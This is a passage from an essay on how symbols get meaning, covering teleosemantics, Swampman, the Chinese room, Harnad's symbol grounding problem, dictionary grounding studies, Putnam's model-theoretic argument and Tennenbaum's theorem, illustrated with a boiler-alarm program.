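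However, the modeller has already divided the boiler's condition into two states that the sender can tell apart, matched one act to each, and given both players the same interests. If we say the circle has come to mean "hot", we are taking "hot" from her payoff rule. In a real plant, a hot boiler may also be under high pressure, and opening the valve may help for both reasons. The payoffs also leave open whether the circle means "boiler 2 is hot" or "open the valve". The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls representations that both describe and direct "pushmi-pullyu representations", and the circle seems to be one.

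### Functions and mistakes

A sender who has nearly mastered the game may still occasionally draw "square" when the boiler is hot. Correlation between signals and states does not justify calling this a mistake, though we would like to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates the problem using a crude causal theory, on which a state represents whatever always causes it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and thinks that there is a cat. Since a fox has now caused this kind of thought, the thought must mean something like "there is a cat or a small fox", which makes Joan right. Similarly, if a broken sensor puts "Hb" into memory when boiler 2 is cold, "Hb" would mean "boiler 2 is too hot or its sensor is broken".

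*Teleosemantics* is the view that a state represents what it has the function of representing. A thing can have a function that it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin because, on the usual account, natural selection preserved such glands for doing so. Many teleosemanticists think that learning can create functions in a similar way. In the signalling game, learning increased the use of the square because it went with cold boilers, so showing it for a hot one is a mistake.

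The sensor at the power plant has a function because engineers installed it for a purpose. But that explanation relies on the engineers' thoughts about boilers. To explain how those thoughts can be about boilers, teleosemanticists need functions that do not depend on anyone's intentions, so they appeal to selection and learning. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) describes the unsolved problem as how representations could have meanings that do not come from an outside interpreter.

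Millikan's theory involves a *producer*, which makes a signal, and a *consumer*, which responds to it. When a beaver senses danger, it splashes the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors survive when there was danger at the time and place of the splash, so on this theory the splash represents danger at that time and place.

This does not require splashes to be reliable. Suppose a dive uses 1 unit of energy and ignoring a predator does harm equivalent to losing 100. Diving is then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 100, so most splashes could be false alarms. They would still represent danger, because diving benefited beavers by helping them escape it. Here, the condition that makes a signal true differs from the condition that makes it worth sending.

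Millikan also requires a systematic *mapping rule* for a whole family of signals. In a honey bee's waggle dance, the length and direction of one part correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. Because changing the length changes the distance represented, the same rule covers dances that no bee has performed before.

David Papineau combines teleosemantics with success semantics. He identifies the object of a desire with the effect for which selection or learning has favoured that desire. A belief's truth condition is then the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. For example, if someone goes to the fridge because of a desire for food and a certain belief, that belief is that there is food in the fridge. This account avoids explaining desires in terms of beliefs, but it still faces the problem of the locked cupboard. Papineau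 also has to explain new desires, such as the desire to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, which selection or learning cannot have favoured before. A possible reply is that such a desire combines concepts that acquired their contents in simpler beliefs and desires.

Shea's own theory requires more of the system's internal workings. The system must produce an outcome in response to a range of inputs and in varied conditions. Selection, learning or a contribution to the system's survival must have stabilised this outcome, although a designer's purpose can replace this history. The system's components must also have a relation to the environment that the system can exploit, such as a correlation or a map-like correspondence. A thermostat wired directly to a bell would fail the first requirement if it responded to only one kind of input. Some critics still think the requirements are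 too weak, since a plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light seems to meet the first.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, puts less weight on biology. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, he proposes that something means what it has been optimised to reflect, whether by evolution, a person or the procedure that trains a language model. This explains why a street map is about the streets and not the reverse, although each carries information about the other. A mapmaker changes the map to fit the streets.

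Demski argues that even lies, which look like a counterexample, get their meaning from society's overall effort to keep words meaningful. A liar who says "the sun is green today" has not fitted her words to the sun, but people in general discourage lying, and they correct someone who says "wire" when she means a hose.

### What the frog's signal means

A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Many of these are flies, which are food for the frog. Philosophers have proposed at least three contents for the signal that its eyes send to its tongue. The table shows whether, under each proposal, the signal would be correct if the frog snapped at a small, edible beetle or at a rolling pellet.

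| Content of the signal | Beetle | Pellet |
|---|---|---|
| "There is frog food" | correct | wrong |
| "There is a fly" | wrong | wrong |
| "There is something small, dark and moving" | correct | correct |

Fodor objected that natural selection cannot determine whether the frog represents flies or small, dark, moving things. Suppose all the small, dark, moving things in its ancestors' environment were flies, and all the flies were small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would then have been equally useful to those ancestors. If the content depends on how we choose to describe the frog's function, teleosemantics has not explained that content.

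Teleosemanticists reply that a more exact account of functions settles the content, but they disagree about what that content is. For Millikan it is frog food, because that is what the tongue mechanism needed to feed the frog's ancestors. Karen Neander considers what the visual system responds to. Nothing in the frog's eye can detect nutritional value, so selection cannot have preserved the eye for detecting it. She concludes that the content is something small, dark and moving. Manolo Martínez prefers something like "there is a fly", because a natural kind explains why these properties occur together.

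Paul Pietroski invented a harder case for Millikan. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation causes some of them to enter a brain state B whenever they see red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the rising sun, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because it helps the kimu avoid the snorf. On Millikan's theory, B therefore means that there are no snorf here, even if no living kimu could recognise one. Pietroski points out that the kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the consequence and replies that what causes a representation may differ from what it represents. On Neander's theory, B represents red.

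Both theories do better with the warm wire in the boiler's sensor. On Millikan's theory, the bell has done its job when "Hb" coincided with a hot boiler, whatever the temperature of the wire. Neander adds that when a system responds to both a nearby cause and a distant one, it represents the distant one if it responds to that cause by responding to the nearby one. The sensor responds to the boiler by responding to its wire, so it represents the boiler.

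But H may mean "above a certain temperature" on Neander's theory and "dangerous" on Millikan's. If the plant installs a boiler that can safely run hotter than the others, "Hb" could be true on the first theory and false on the second. An engineer can check the specification, but there is no specification for the frog's signal, so some philosophers accept that the signal has no exact content. Bergman compares this to vagueness and sees good reasons to think that it does not extend to human beliefs.

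### A duplicate without a history

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact physical duplicate of him. This "Swampman" would talk as Davidson did, and Davidson's friends would notice no difference. But Swampman's brain states have no history of selection or learning. Standard forms of teleosemantics therefore imply that they have no functions and are about nothing, which many people find hard to believe.

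Millikan and Neander reply that such intuitions can be wrong. In 1700, people could imagine water that was not H₂O, although water is H₂O. Similarly, we may be able to imagine thoughts without a history even if such thoughts are impossible. Papineau allows that Swampman might have thoughts, but holds that teleosemantics describes only what thoughts are in the actual world. Peter Schulte objects that this concedes too much, because if thoughts without a history are possible, having thoughts cannot consist only in having a certain history.

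Demski treats the problem as a choice between two senses of "optimised". Thoughts are optimised in the historical sense if something actually optimised them, and in the structural sense if one can predict them well by assuming that they serve a purpose. Swampman's thoughts are optimised in the structural sense from the start. However, if that sense is enough for meaning, random gas particles that briefly form "1+1=2" would also mean something. James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted Demski's post, suggests that the gas has no meaning because, unlike Swampman, it lacks a mechanism that produces signals for another to use.

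If we choose the historical sense, Swampman may soon have meaningful thoughts. Demski suggests that his brain would begin to optimise them as soon as he looked around. This seems right if learning can create functions, and it makes the objection less serious, though the objection still applies to Swampman's first moments.

The example also shows a limit on what historical content can explain. Suppose a fault in a spare computer with the same wiring happens to write an exact copy of the boiler program into its memory. The spare will ring the bell in the same situations as the original, so their different histories make no difference to what the two machines do next. But history does help to explain why the original's signals fit the boilers, since engineers built it and kept it for that reason, while the copy's signals fit by luck.

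### Truth conditions without a model in the machine

Neither the chicken nor the signalling players need model theory, but these theories still keep reference, which Kowalski tried to remove. They all specify what must be the case for a belief or signal to be true, such as that the caterpillars are poisonous or that there is danger near the splash. They also try to explain, without semantic words, why it has that truth condition. Field found this kind of explanation missing from Tarski's theory.

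Model theory and success semantics can therefore work together. Success or selection might determine what names and predicates stand for, and Tarski's clauses would then give the truth conditions of sentences with "not", "and" and "all". Millikan's mapping rule already resembles part of an interpretation, except that past use picks it out rather than a logician. One difficulty is that actions succeed or fail because of whole beliefs, and nobody acts on the concept of snow alone. *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* describes how such theories can reply that the concept refers to snow because of its distinctive role in the success of actions that concern snow.

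The same work notes that these theories explain the truth of beliefs by the success of actions. People usually do the reverse and say that the woman got her cookies because her belief was true. If a true belief is by definition one whose truth condition guarantees success, that explanation seems nearly empty. A defender can reply that she got them because they were in the cupboard, which is informative. Ramsey would probably have agreed, since he thought that calling a statement true just repeats it, perhaps with more emphasis. He wanted instead to explain how a belief comes to be, for example, the belief that Caesar was murdered.

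McDermott's engineer still needs truth conditions of her own, because she has to judge a new rule before the program has acted on it and produced any successes. But if past successes have already made H stand for the boilers that are too hot, she can ask whether every boiler due for inspection is too hot.

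## The case that symbols must be tied to perception

The boiler program works because its engineers already knew what boilers and heat were. Some philosophers and psychologists conclude that the program's symbols have meaning for the engineers but not for the program. They think a machine's symbols can have meaning of their own only if the machine can perceive at least some of the things the symbols stand for. On this view, neither a logician's interpretation nor ten years of well-timed alarms would be enough to give the symbols such meaning.

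### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) attacked what he called "strong AI", the doctrine that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The program could use its general information about restaurants to answer that he did not eat the hamburger, which the story doesn't mention.

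Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. He knows no Chinese, and he sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching symbols by shape. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of the story. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand the story either.

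One reply is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that this whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Defenders can respond that his head would now contain two systems, and that the one for Chinese understands the story even though the one for English does not. Searle's argument against this relies mostly on his finding it absurd.

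### Adding a camera and arms

The "robot reply" concerns whether inputs and outputs make the difference. If the computer controlled a robot that had a camera and could walk, hammer nails and eat, its symbol for "hamburger" would be connected with hamburgers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links this reply to causal theories of reference, such as Kripke's.

Searle pointed out that anyone who makes the robot reply already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this. He just has more symbols to match, so Searle concluded that the camera and arms add no understanding.

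A clerk could replace the program at the power plant in the same way. When a slip marked "Hb" drops into his tray, he looks up a rule and pushes a slip marked "Ab" through a slot, which rings the bell. The alarms are as useful as before, even if he has never heard of boilers. He is much like Kowalski's agent, which receives only sentences and cannot tell whether they come from a real kitchen.

The robot reply is harder to dismiss than the systems reply, because the man in the robot does only part of the robot's work. The camera turns light into symbols before they reach him. If he also did the camera's work by looking at the hamburgers himself, he could learn which symbols go with them. His failure to understand the symbols is therefore weak evidence that the whole robot doesn't understand them.

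Searle admitted that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to assume it had a mind. But he would drop this assumption if he learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. In his view, understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, and whether other materials could have them is an empirical question. He did not identify these powers, so his account does not help an engineer decide what else a robot would need.

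The argument is also about understanding, which is different from reference. The clerk's slips might refer to boiler 2 although he does not know this, just as a letter can be about boiler 2 although the postman delivering it cannot read it. Teleosemantics explains how the slips could refer to the boiler. Searle would reply that the slips are about the boiler only for the people who set up the system and read its results.

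### A dictionary without a way out

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, turned this reply into a problem for anyone who models the mind as a symbol system. He defined such a system by eight features:

1. It contains physical tokens whose shapes are arbitrary, such as marks on paper.
2. Explicit rules govern what happens to the tokens.
3. The rules themselves consist of tokens.
4. The rules respond only to the tokens' shapes.
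5. They work by combining and recombining tokens.
6. Some tokens are simple.
7. Others are strings of simple ones.
8. One can systematically interpret the whole system as meaning something.

A thermostat behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it doesn't qualify because it doesn't contain this rule. The boiler program qualifies if it stores its rules as strings.

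The eighth feature requires only that someone can interpret the symbols. Harnad compared a symbol system to a book, whose words have meaning because of what is in its readers' heads. He asked how the meaning could be "intrinsic" to the system instead. Model theory cannot answer this, since it only describes the interpretations he already assumes exist. Hayes's method of adding axioms until the unwanted models disappear would not help either, because it adds more symbols of the same kind.

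Harnad illustrated the problem by imagining someone learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. This would be very hard even for someone who already speaks another language, though people who decipher ancient scripts have done something similar by relying on their own language and their knowledge of the world. For someone with no first language, he thought it would be impossible, even with access to everything ever written in Chinese, because every definition would lead only to more meaningless symbols.

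Fodor's standard answer was that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world in the right way. Harnad did not deny this, but thought finding the right connection was almost the whole problem of explaining cognition.

### From horses to zebras

Harnad's own proposal starts from two abilities. People can *discriminate* things, which means judging how alike they are, and they can *identify* them, which means giving the same name to everything of one kind. He explained these abilities, and then language, in four steps:

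- An *iconic representation* is an analog copy of what reaches the senses, such as the shape that a horse casts on the retina. By superimposing two icons, a system can measure how much they differ without knowing what either of them shows.
- A *categorical representation* keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from whatever one might confuse with them. Icons alone cannot do this because they blend into one another, so that no icon marks where horses end and mules begin. Some feature detectors may be innate, but people learn most of them.
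- A *name*, such as "horse", is an arbitrary response that the system gives whenever it detects the features. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn the connection by guessing names for icons and adjusting itself when it receives the right ones.
- A *composed symbol* combines names. If "horse" and "stripes" already have such connections, the system can define "zebra" as "horse & stripes". Someone who had never seen a zebra could then recognise one.

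Harnad calls names "an inert taxonomy" if they can't be combined to state anything. Combining them also requires words like "not" and "all", which he mentions only in a note. No feature of a horse corresponds to "not", and the inferentialists' rules seem to explain its meaning better than perception does.

Harnad proposed two tests for whether a system's symbols are grounded. The system must have the eight features, and be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. The boiler program fails the second test because it could not tell a boiler from a kettle, even though a sensor connects "Hb" with the temperature of one boiler. Harnad called the requirement at full human scale the "Total Turing Test". The ordinary Turing Test only checks whether a machine can exchange written messages like a person, and the man in the Chinese room passes it.

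So Harnad did not think useful output was enough to ground symbols, but he did not think it always required grounding either, since he held that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind. If ungrounded symbols can do everything engineers want from an automated dictionary, for example, he saw no reason to demand more. He did suspect that grounding would improve performance in robotics and machine vision.

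Harnad's network also learns from success, though his account sounds very different from success semantics. The network keeps the features that lead to the right names and drops the others. His account therefore has the same problem as the frog example, since a network trained only on horses and mules could have learned any of several categories that fit all its training examples.

Harnad discussed a related case from Kripke. People first used the word "gold" for a shiny yellow metal and later discovered fool's gold, which had the same visible features. Harnad said that "gold" was still the right word for what they had been trying to pick out. This is plausible, but it means their feature detectors had not determined what the word referred to. If their intentions determined it, Harnad has to explain how they could intend to pick out gold before they could tell it from fool's gold.

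### How few words need grounding

If composition works as Harnad claims, a speaker needs direct grounding for only some of her words. In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues (2008) showed how to calculate that number. They treated a dictionary as a network with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps to define. Their example has 15 words, and someone who knows five of them can learn the rest from definitions in four rounds.

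| Round | New words | Their definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | bad, light, not, or, thing | already known |
| 1 | dark, good | "not light", "not bad" |
| 2 | color, eatable | "dark or light", "good" |
| 3 | fruit, red, yellow | "eatable thing", "dark color", "light color" |
| 4 | apple, banana, tomato | "red fruit", "yellow fruit", "red fruit" |

Four words would not be enough. "Good" and "bad" define each other, as do "dark" and "light", while "not", "or" and "thing" each appear in their own definitions. These are five separate circles, and a learner who knows no word in a circle cannot learn any of its words from their definitions. Blondin Massé and colleagues proved that, in general, a set of known words is enough to learn the whole dictionary if and only if it contains at least one word from every circle.

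Finding the smallest such set is very hard for large networks. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues found it for two small dictionaries and came close for two larger ones. They first found each dictionary's *kernel*, the words left after repeatedly removing every word that no remaining definition uses.

| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest set found |
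|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The smallest sets contain about 1.5% of each dictionary's words, but the number depends on the method. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (Picard, Lord and colleagues, 2013) implies about 5% in its abstract. The 2014 study counted only the first meaning of each word and ignored word order. It also left out words like "not" and "or", which are among the hardest to learn by pointing at things. "Not" and "or" were two of the five starting words in the small example.

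A learner can also reach a word without knowing exactly what it means. In the small dictionary, "apple" and "tomato" have the same definition, so a learner who reached both could not tell an apple from a tomato. Real definitions are better but still approximate, and Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues claimed only that a few hundred grounded words would be enough "in principle". They thought that people learn from both experience and definitions throughout their lives.

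These studies examine only connections between words, so they cannot show that perception grounds the starting words. Data on how people learn words offer some indirect evidence. In the 2014 study, words in the kernel were more common than the rest and people learned them earlier, as one would expect if they came before definitions. One would also expect such words to be concrete, but the evidence for that is poor. Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, converted the definitions in eight dictionaries into networks of concepts and simplified the networks. People learn the remaining concepts earlier, but those concepts are also more abstract.

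### Robots that invent their own words

Harnad's network learns names from someone who already knows them. In the Talking Heads experiment, which began in 1999, the computer scientist Luc Steels and his colleagues let software agents invent the names. The agents took turns controlling pairs of movable cameras that faced a board with coloured shapes. They started with no words or categories, but they could measure properties such as colour, size and position.

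The agents played a naming game in which the hearer guesses what the speaker is talking about. Suppose the board shows a red circle on the left and a red square on the right. The speaker chooses the circle and looks for a category that distinguishes it from the square. Both shapes are red, so the speaker can't use colour. It might instead divide the board into left and right halves and invent the word "wobo" for "left". The hearer then guesses which shape "wobo" refers to. If it guesses wrong, the speaker indicates the circle, and the hearer stores its own category that would have picked it out. Both agents strengthen the associations that lead to success and weaken competing ones.

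If the hearer has taken "wobo" to mean "round", the two agents will understand each other until they meet a circle on the right. Even so, over many games, populations of agents developed shared vocabularies that usually worked. Steels's experiment goes further than Lewis's signalling game, where the modeller decides the states in advance, because Steels's agents had to draw the category boundaries themselves.

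In "The Symbol Grounding Problem Has Been Solved. So What's Next?" (2008), Steels argued that robots in some experiments form their own categories, connect them to the world through their own sensors and agree on words for them, so the meanings no longer come from the programmers.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi set a stricter standard in a 2005 review, "Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem". Under their "zero semantical commitment condition", designers may not build meanings into a system and nobody may supply them from outside, but the system may use its own abilities to perceive, compute and act. They examined fifteen years of proposals and concluded that none met the condition. Harnad's proposal fails because the feedback that trains his network comes from a teacher who already knows which animals are horses.

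It is less clear whether the Talking Heads meet this condition. Nobody told the agents what "wobo" means, but Steels's team chose which properties they could measure, wrote the rules of the game and decided what counted as success. The condition allows the agents to measure colour if that is just a perceptual ability. But if choosing colour rather than, say, the age of the paint already determines what matters to the agents, the designers have supplied some of the meaning. A very strict reading would also exclude children, who learn most words from people who already know them. Searle would probably still object, since he could do the agents' symbol manipulation without knowing that there was a board.

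### Thinking without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, rejects the assumption, shared by Harnad and Steels, that only beings that can sense, or once could, are able to think. Against it, he imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had senses or even mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, a floating man who comes into existence in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and still knows that he exists. Unlike a pure thinker, the floating man has the capacity to sense but has nothing to sense at the time.

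Chalmers says we can apparently conceive of a pure thinker that judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. He takes this as a reason to believe that such a being is possible, unless something shows otherwise. One theory that might do so is that all concepts consist partly of sensory representations. That is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and he reports that studies of people favour the view that mathematical representations do not belong to any one sense. Another is that all thought depends on relations to one's surroundings, which seems right for "water" but not for "plus".

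Mathematical words are a serious difficulty for Harnad's account because people can see pairs of objects but not the number two. Harnad could say that we learn "two" from such pairs and compose "prime" from simpler words, as he says we do with "zebra". But we can't check the definition of "prime" by looking at a prime number, as we can check the definition of "zebra" when we see one. In a note, he suggests only that mathematicians' intuitions are "perhaps" grounded in iconic and categorical representations too.

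Chalmers accepts that senses matter for many other concepts. A pure thinker could not fully grasp "red" or "loud", and it could not think about Barack Obama by name, because nothing would connect it to him. It could still think about causes, laws and its own thoughts. If it could exchange written messages with people, it could use the name "Obama" as they do, and their use would connect it to him. At the power plant, such a being might understand temperature as a quantity in physical laws without knowing what heat feels like.

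Harnad can object that Chalmers has assumed what needs explaining. Imagining a being that thinks about the number two assumes that its symbols already have meaning, and the example does not show where that meaning comes from. Chalmers says he is not offering a full theory, but he suggests that concepts like "two" get their content largely from their role in the thinker's reasoning. This view is close to inferentialism, except that he thinks the resulting thoughts have ordinary truth conditions. If he is right, perception is only one way for symbols to get their meaning, and "hot" may need it even though "two" does not.

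## Can use settle what a symbol refers to?

Inferentialists, teleosemanticists and Harnad all explain a symbol's meaning by some part of how people or machines use it. In the late 1970s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that even the total use of a language does not settle what its words refer to. His simplest argument works with only a few objects.

### A reshuffled plant

Suppose a plant has three boilers and a pump. Boiler 2 is too hot. Boiler 3 is not, but it needs an alarm because it is low on water. The pump feeds boilers 1 and 2. The plant's program uses the name b, the predicates H and A as before, and F for "feeds".

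We can now replace every referent with the next one in a cycle, so that boiler 2 replaces boiler 1, boiler 3 replaces boiler 2, the pump replaces boiler 3, and boiler 1 replaces the pump.

| Symbol | Intended interpretation | Reshuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| b | boiler 2 | boiler 3 |
| H | boiler 2 | boiler 3 |
| A | boiler 2, boiler 3 | boiler 3, the pump |
| F | pump and boiler 1, pump and boiler 2 | boiler 1 and boiler 2, boiler 1 and boiler 3 |

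Hb is true in both interpretations, since the referent of b is in the set for H each time. "Something feeds b" is also true in both, because of the pump in the intended interpretation and because of boiler 1 in the reshuffled one. False sentences also stay false, such as "Everything that is A is H", which is false in the intended interpretation because of boiler 3 and in the reshuffled one because of the pump.

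The same method works for any interpretation. Let D be the domain and π a one-to-one map from D onto itself. Replace the referent d of each name with π(d), and each pair (d, e) in the set for a two-place predicate with (π(d), π(e)), and do the same for other predicates. A simple sentence like Hb is then true if and only if it was true before. The truth of a sentence built with "not" or "and" depends only on the truth of its parts, and "for all x" still covers the whole of D, because π only rearranges it. So every sentence keeps its truth value.

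Button points out in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments* that no further sentence of the language could distinguish the two interpretations. The proof requires very little set theory, so a philosopher who accepts ordinary mathematics can hardly reject it.

PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* gives the example of the word "cat", which might apply to cherries on a reshuffled interpretation. Putnam was arguing against metaphysical realism, the view that the world consists of a fixed totality of mind-independent objects and that truth is a correspondence between words and these objects. He thought we should reject this view if it implies that nothing settles what "cat" refers to. He did not think that we might be talking about cherries.

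### Just more theory

Putnam anticipated the objection that people learn the word "cat" from cats. He distinguished *theoretical constraints*, which are roughly the sentences that speakers accept, from *operational constraints*, which tie sentences to observations and measurements. "Count Hb as true when boiler 2's sensor passes the limit" is an operational constraint. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam argued that both kinds together, which he called the "total use" of the language, do not fix a unique interpretation. A constraint like the one on Hb only determines when a sentence counts as true, and the reshuffled interpretation makes the same sentences true at the same times. Khlentzos (2025), in *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, concludes that the realist must explain what else an interpretation has to satisfy.

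Causal theorists answer that b refers to boiler 2 because boiler 2 affects the program's use of b through a sensor and a cable, and boiler 3 does not. Putnam replied that this is "just more theory". If we add the sentence "b refers to whatever causes the readings on line 2" to the program's language, we can reshuffle the referents of "refers" and "causes" along with the rest. "Causes" then stands for some other relation, which boiler 3 has to whatever "the readings on line 2" now denotes, so the added sentence is still true. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, causality thus becomes just another relation.

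David Lewis, among others, thought that this reply misses the point. A causal theorist claims that causation itself, rather than the truth of a sentence about causation, makes b refer to boiler 2. If an engineer moves the cable to boiler 3, she changes which boiler affects the program, however anyone interprets the word "causes".

This answer seems right, because Putnam gave no good reason to think that a fact can help fix reference only if someone states it. But a causal theorist still has to explain why this causal relation amounts to reference when many others don't. The wire in the sensor and the factory that made the sensor also cause the readings.

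Lewis himself relied more on differences between properties. Things that are too hot have something in common, but on the reshuffled interpretation H stands for whatever comes after a hot thing in an arbitrary order, and those things need not have anything in common. Lewis held that when several interpretations fit our use of a language equally well, the correct one gives our predicates the most *natural* properties. He also held that a property's naturalness doesn't depend on us.

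Naturalness can't always settle what a symbol refers to. Suppose boilers 2 and 3 are both too hot and are alike in every way that the program's predicates describe. Swapping them doesn't change the set for any predicate, so the predicates are just as natural as before. But b now refers to boiler 3 instead of boiler 2. Something like the cable has to settle which boiler b names.

Lewis and the causal theorists also accept Putnam's point that use does not settle reference if "use" means accepting certain sentences in response to certain observations. To settle it, Lewis adds a fact about properties, and causal theorists add a fact about what produces the observations.

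### The same alarms on either interpretation

If the designer replaces the intended interpretation in her notebook with the reshuffled one, the program's strings stay the same, so the bell rings at the same moments. One could conclude either that reference plays no role in how the program works, or that outputs and theory alone don't determine what the symbols refer to, so something else must.

The first conclusion also assumes that reference could matter only if changing an interpretation on paper changed what the machine does. But changing a description rarely changes the thing described. A fairer test is to change the connection between the symbol and the boiler. If someone swaps the sensor cables of boilers 2 and 3, the program stays the same, but "Hb" now appears when boiler 3 is too hot. Staff who respond to the alarm by cooling boiler 2 will cool the wrong boiler. So the connection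 between b and boiler 2 affects outcomes. Those who think reference isn't needed to explain outcomes must argue that this connection is not reference, or that an engineer can describe everything important about it without using the word "reference".

Those who draw the second conclusion must identify the extra fact that settles reference. They must also show that the fact picks out a single referent, and the dispute about what the frog's signal means suggests that this is hard to do.

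McDermott's case for denotation holds under either interpretation, since the reshuffled one makes the same rules true. An engineer who used the reshuffled interpretation to check the rule that every boiler due for inspection is too hot would reach the right verdict, though in an absurd way. So the designer needs some definite interpretation, and the intended one is the easiest to work with, but that doesn't show that it is the only correct one.

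### Numbers after all the ordinary numbers

The number 7 has no causal connection to the numeral "7", so causal theories are little help with arithmetic. But reshuffling matters less there. *Structuralists* hold that arithmetic is about an arrangement with a first element, a next one, and so on, and that any objects arranged this way will do. Reshuffling the objects preserves the arrangement. However, the usual axioms of arithmetic are also true of other arrangements, which is a difficulty for structuralists.

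These axioms, called Peano arithmetic, state that every number has a successor, that 0 is not the successor of anything, and that different numbers have different successors. They also give rules for addition and multiplication. Finally, they include induction for every property that the language can express, meaning that if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then all numbers have it.

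One can build a model with a different arrangement by adding a new name c and the infinitely many sentences "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1", and so on. Any derivation of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these sentences, and the ordinary numbers make those true if c stands for a large enough number. So no contradiction can be derived, and by the completeness theorem, all the sentences together have a model. In this model, c is greater than every ordinary number, and repeatedly subtracting 1 from c never reaches an ordinary number.

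Such a model is called *non-standard*. The same construction works starting from all the true sentences in the language of arithmetic instead of the axioms, so even someone who accepted all of them would not rule out non-standard models.

### Fixing the numbers by calculating

In 1959, Stanley Tennenbaum proved that no countable non-standard model of Peano arithmetic has computable addition or multiplication. A model is countable if its elements can be labelled with the natural numbers. Its addition is computable if, for some labelling, a program can calculate the label of a sum from the labels of the two elements added. Hermes and Kirst (2024) generalised the result in *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory*.

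The logician Peter Smith (2014), in *Tennenbaum's Theorem*, sets out a proof in stages, and the main idea is as follows:

1. Number all computer programs. Some eventually stop with output 0, and others with output 1. No program can answer "yes" for every program of the first kind and "no" for every program of the second, while always giving some answer for the rest.
2. Every non-standard model contains an element d that stores such a set of answers. The answer for program n is "yes" if the nth prime number divides d, and "no" otherwise.
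3. If addition in the model were computable, a program could find these answers. The third prime is 5, for example. To test whether 5 divides d, the program would search for an element q such that q + q + q + q + q is equal to d or falls short of it by 1, 2, 3 or 4. Exactly one such q exists, so the search would end.
4. This program would do what step 1 rules out, so addition in the model is not computable.

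Halbach and Horsten (2005), in *Computational Structuralism*, use Tennenbaum's theorem to explain how we single out the ordinary numbers. They argue that objects we can't calculate with are not numbers. A model is therefore intended only if its order, addition and multiplication are computable, and by the theorem, only the standard arrangement satisfies this. Requiring only a computable order would not be enough, since some non-standard models have one.

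Mathematicians usually define "computable" for functions on the natural numbers, and using that definition here would make the explanation circular. Halbach and Horsten therefore start from the practical notion of an effective procedure for manipulating symbols. People have such procedures for many purposes, such as checking whether an expression is well formed. Halbach and Horsten connect this notion with the theorem through Church's thesis, which implies that whatever such a procedure can calculate is computable in the mathematical sense.

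Horsten later restated the view in *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen*. He holds that our principles of arithmetic, together with our use of an algorithm for sums, determine what our arithmetical words refer to. Carrara, Martino and Plebani (2016) call these the "know-that" and "know-how" components. Speakers have to use an algorithm, but they don't have to know that they do. Because they apply it to numerals, Horsten suggests that the intended models consist of numerals. He contrasts numerals with a series of a star, some mud, a shoe and other objects in random order. These objects could have the same structure as the numbers, but nobody could calculate with them.

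This is a direct attempt to show that use settles reference. Button and Smith object in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem* that it would not convince anyone who doubted that we can single out the standard model. An addition procedure is computable if it always finishes in a finite number of steps, but their imagined sceptic, Thoralf, can ask what "finite number" means. If he doesn't know how we exclude c from the numbers, he also doesn't know how we exclude calculations that take c steps.

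Button and Smith compare the argument with a much simpler one. If every element of a model has only finitely many elements before it, the model is standard, so one might claim that we single out the numbers by knowing how to count down from any of them. Halbach and Horsten would agree that this begs the question, because it relies on "finitely many". Button and Smith say that relying on "computable" also begs the question, though less obviously.

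They also reject the appeal to practice. People have only ever added fairly small numbers, so to talk about sums of any size, we have to say what we could do "in principle", which means in any finite number of steps. Walter Dean defended a version of the argument in 2002 but later turned against it. In *Models and Computability* (2014), he argues that the theorem suggests that parts of our vocabulary for computation are relative to a model.

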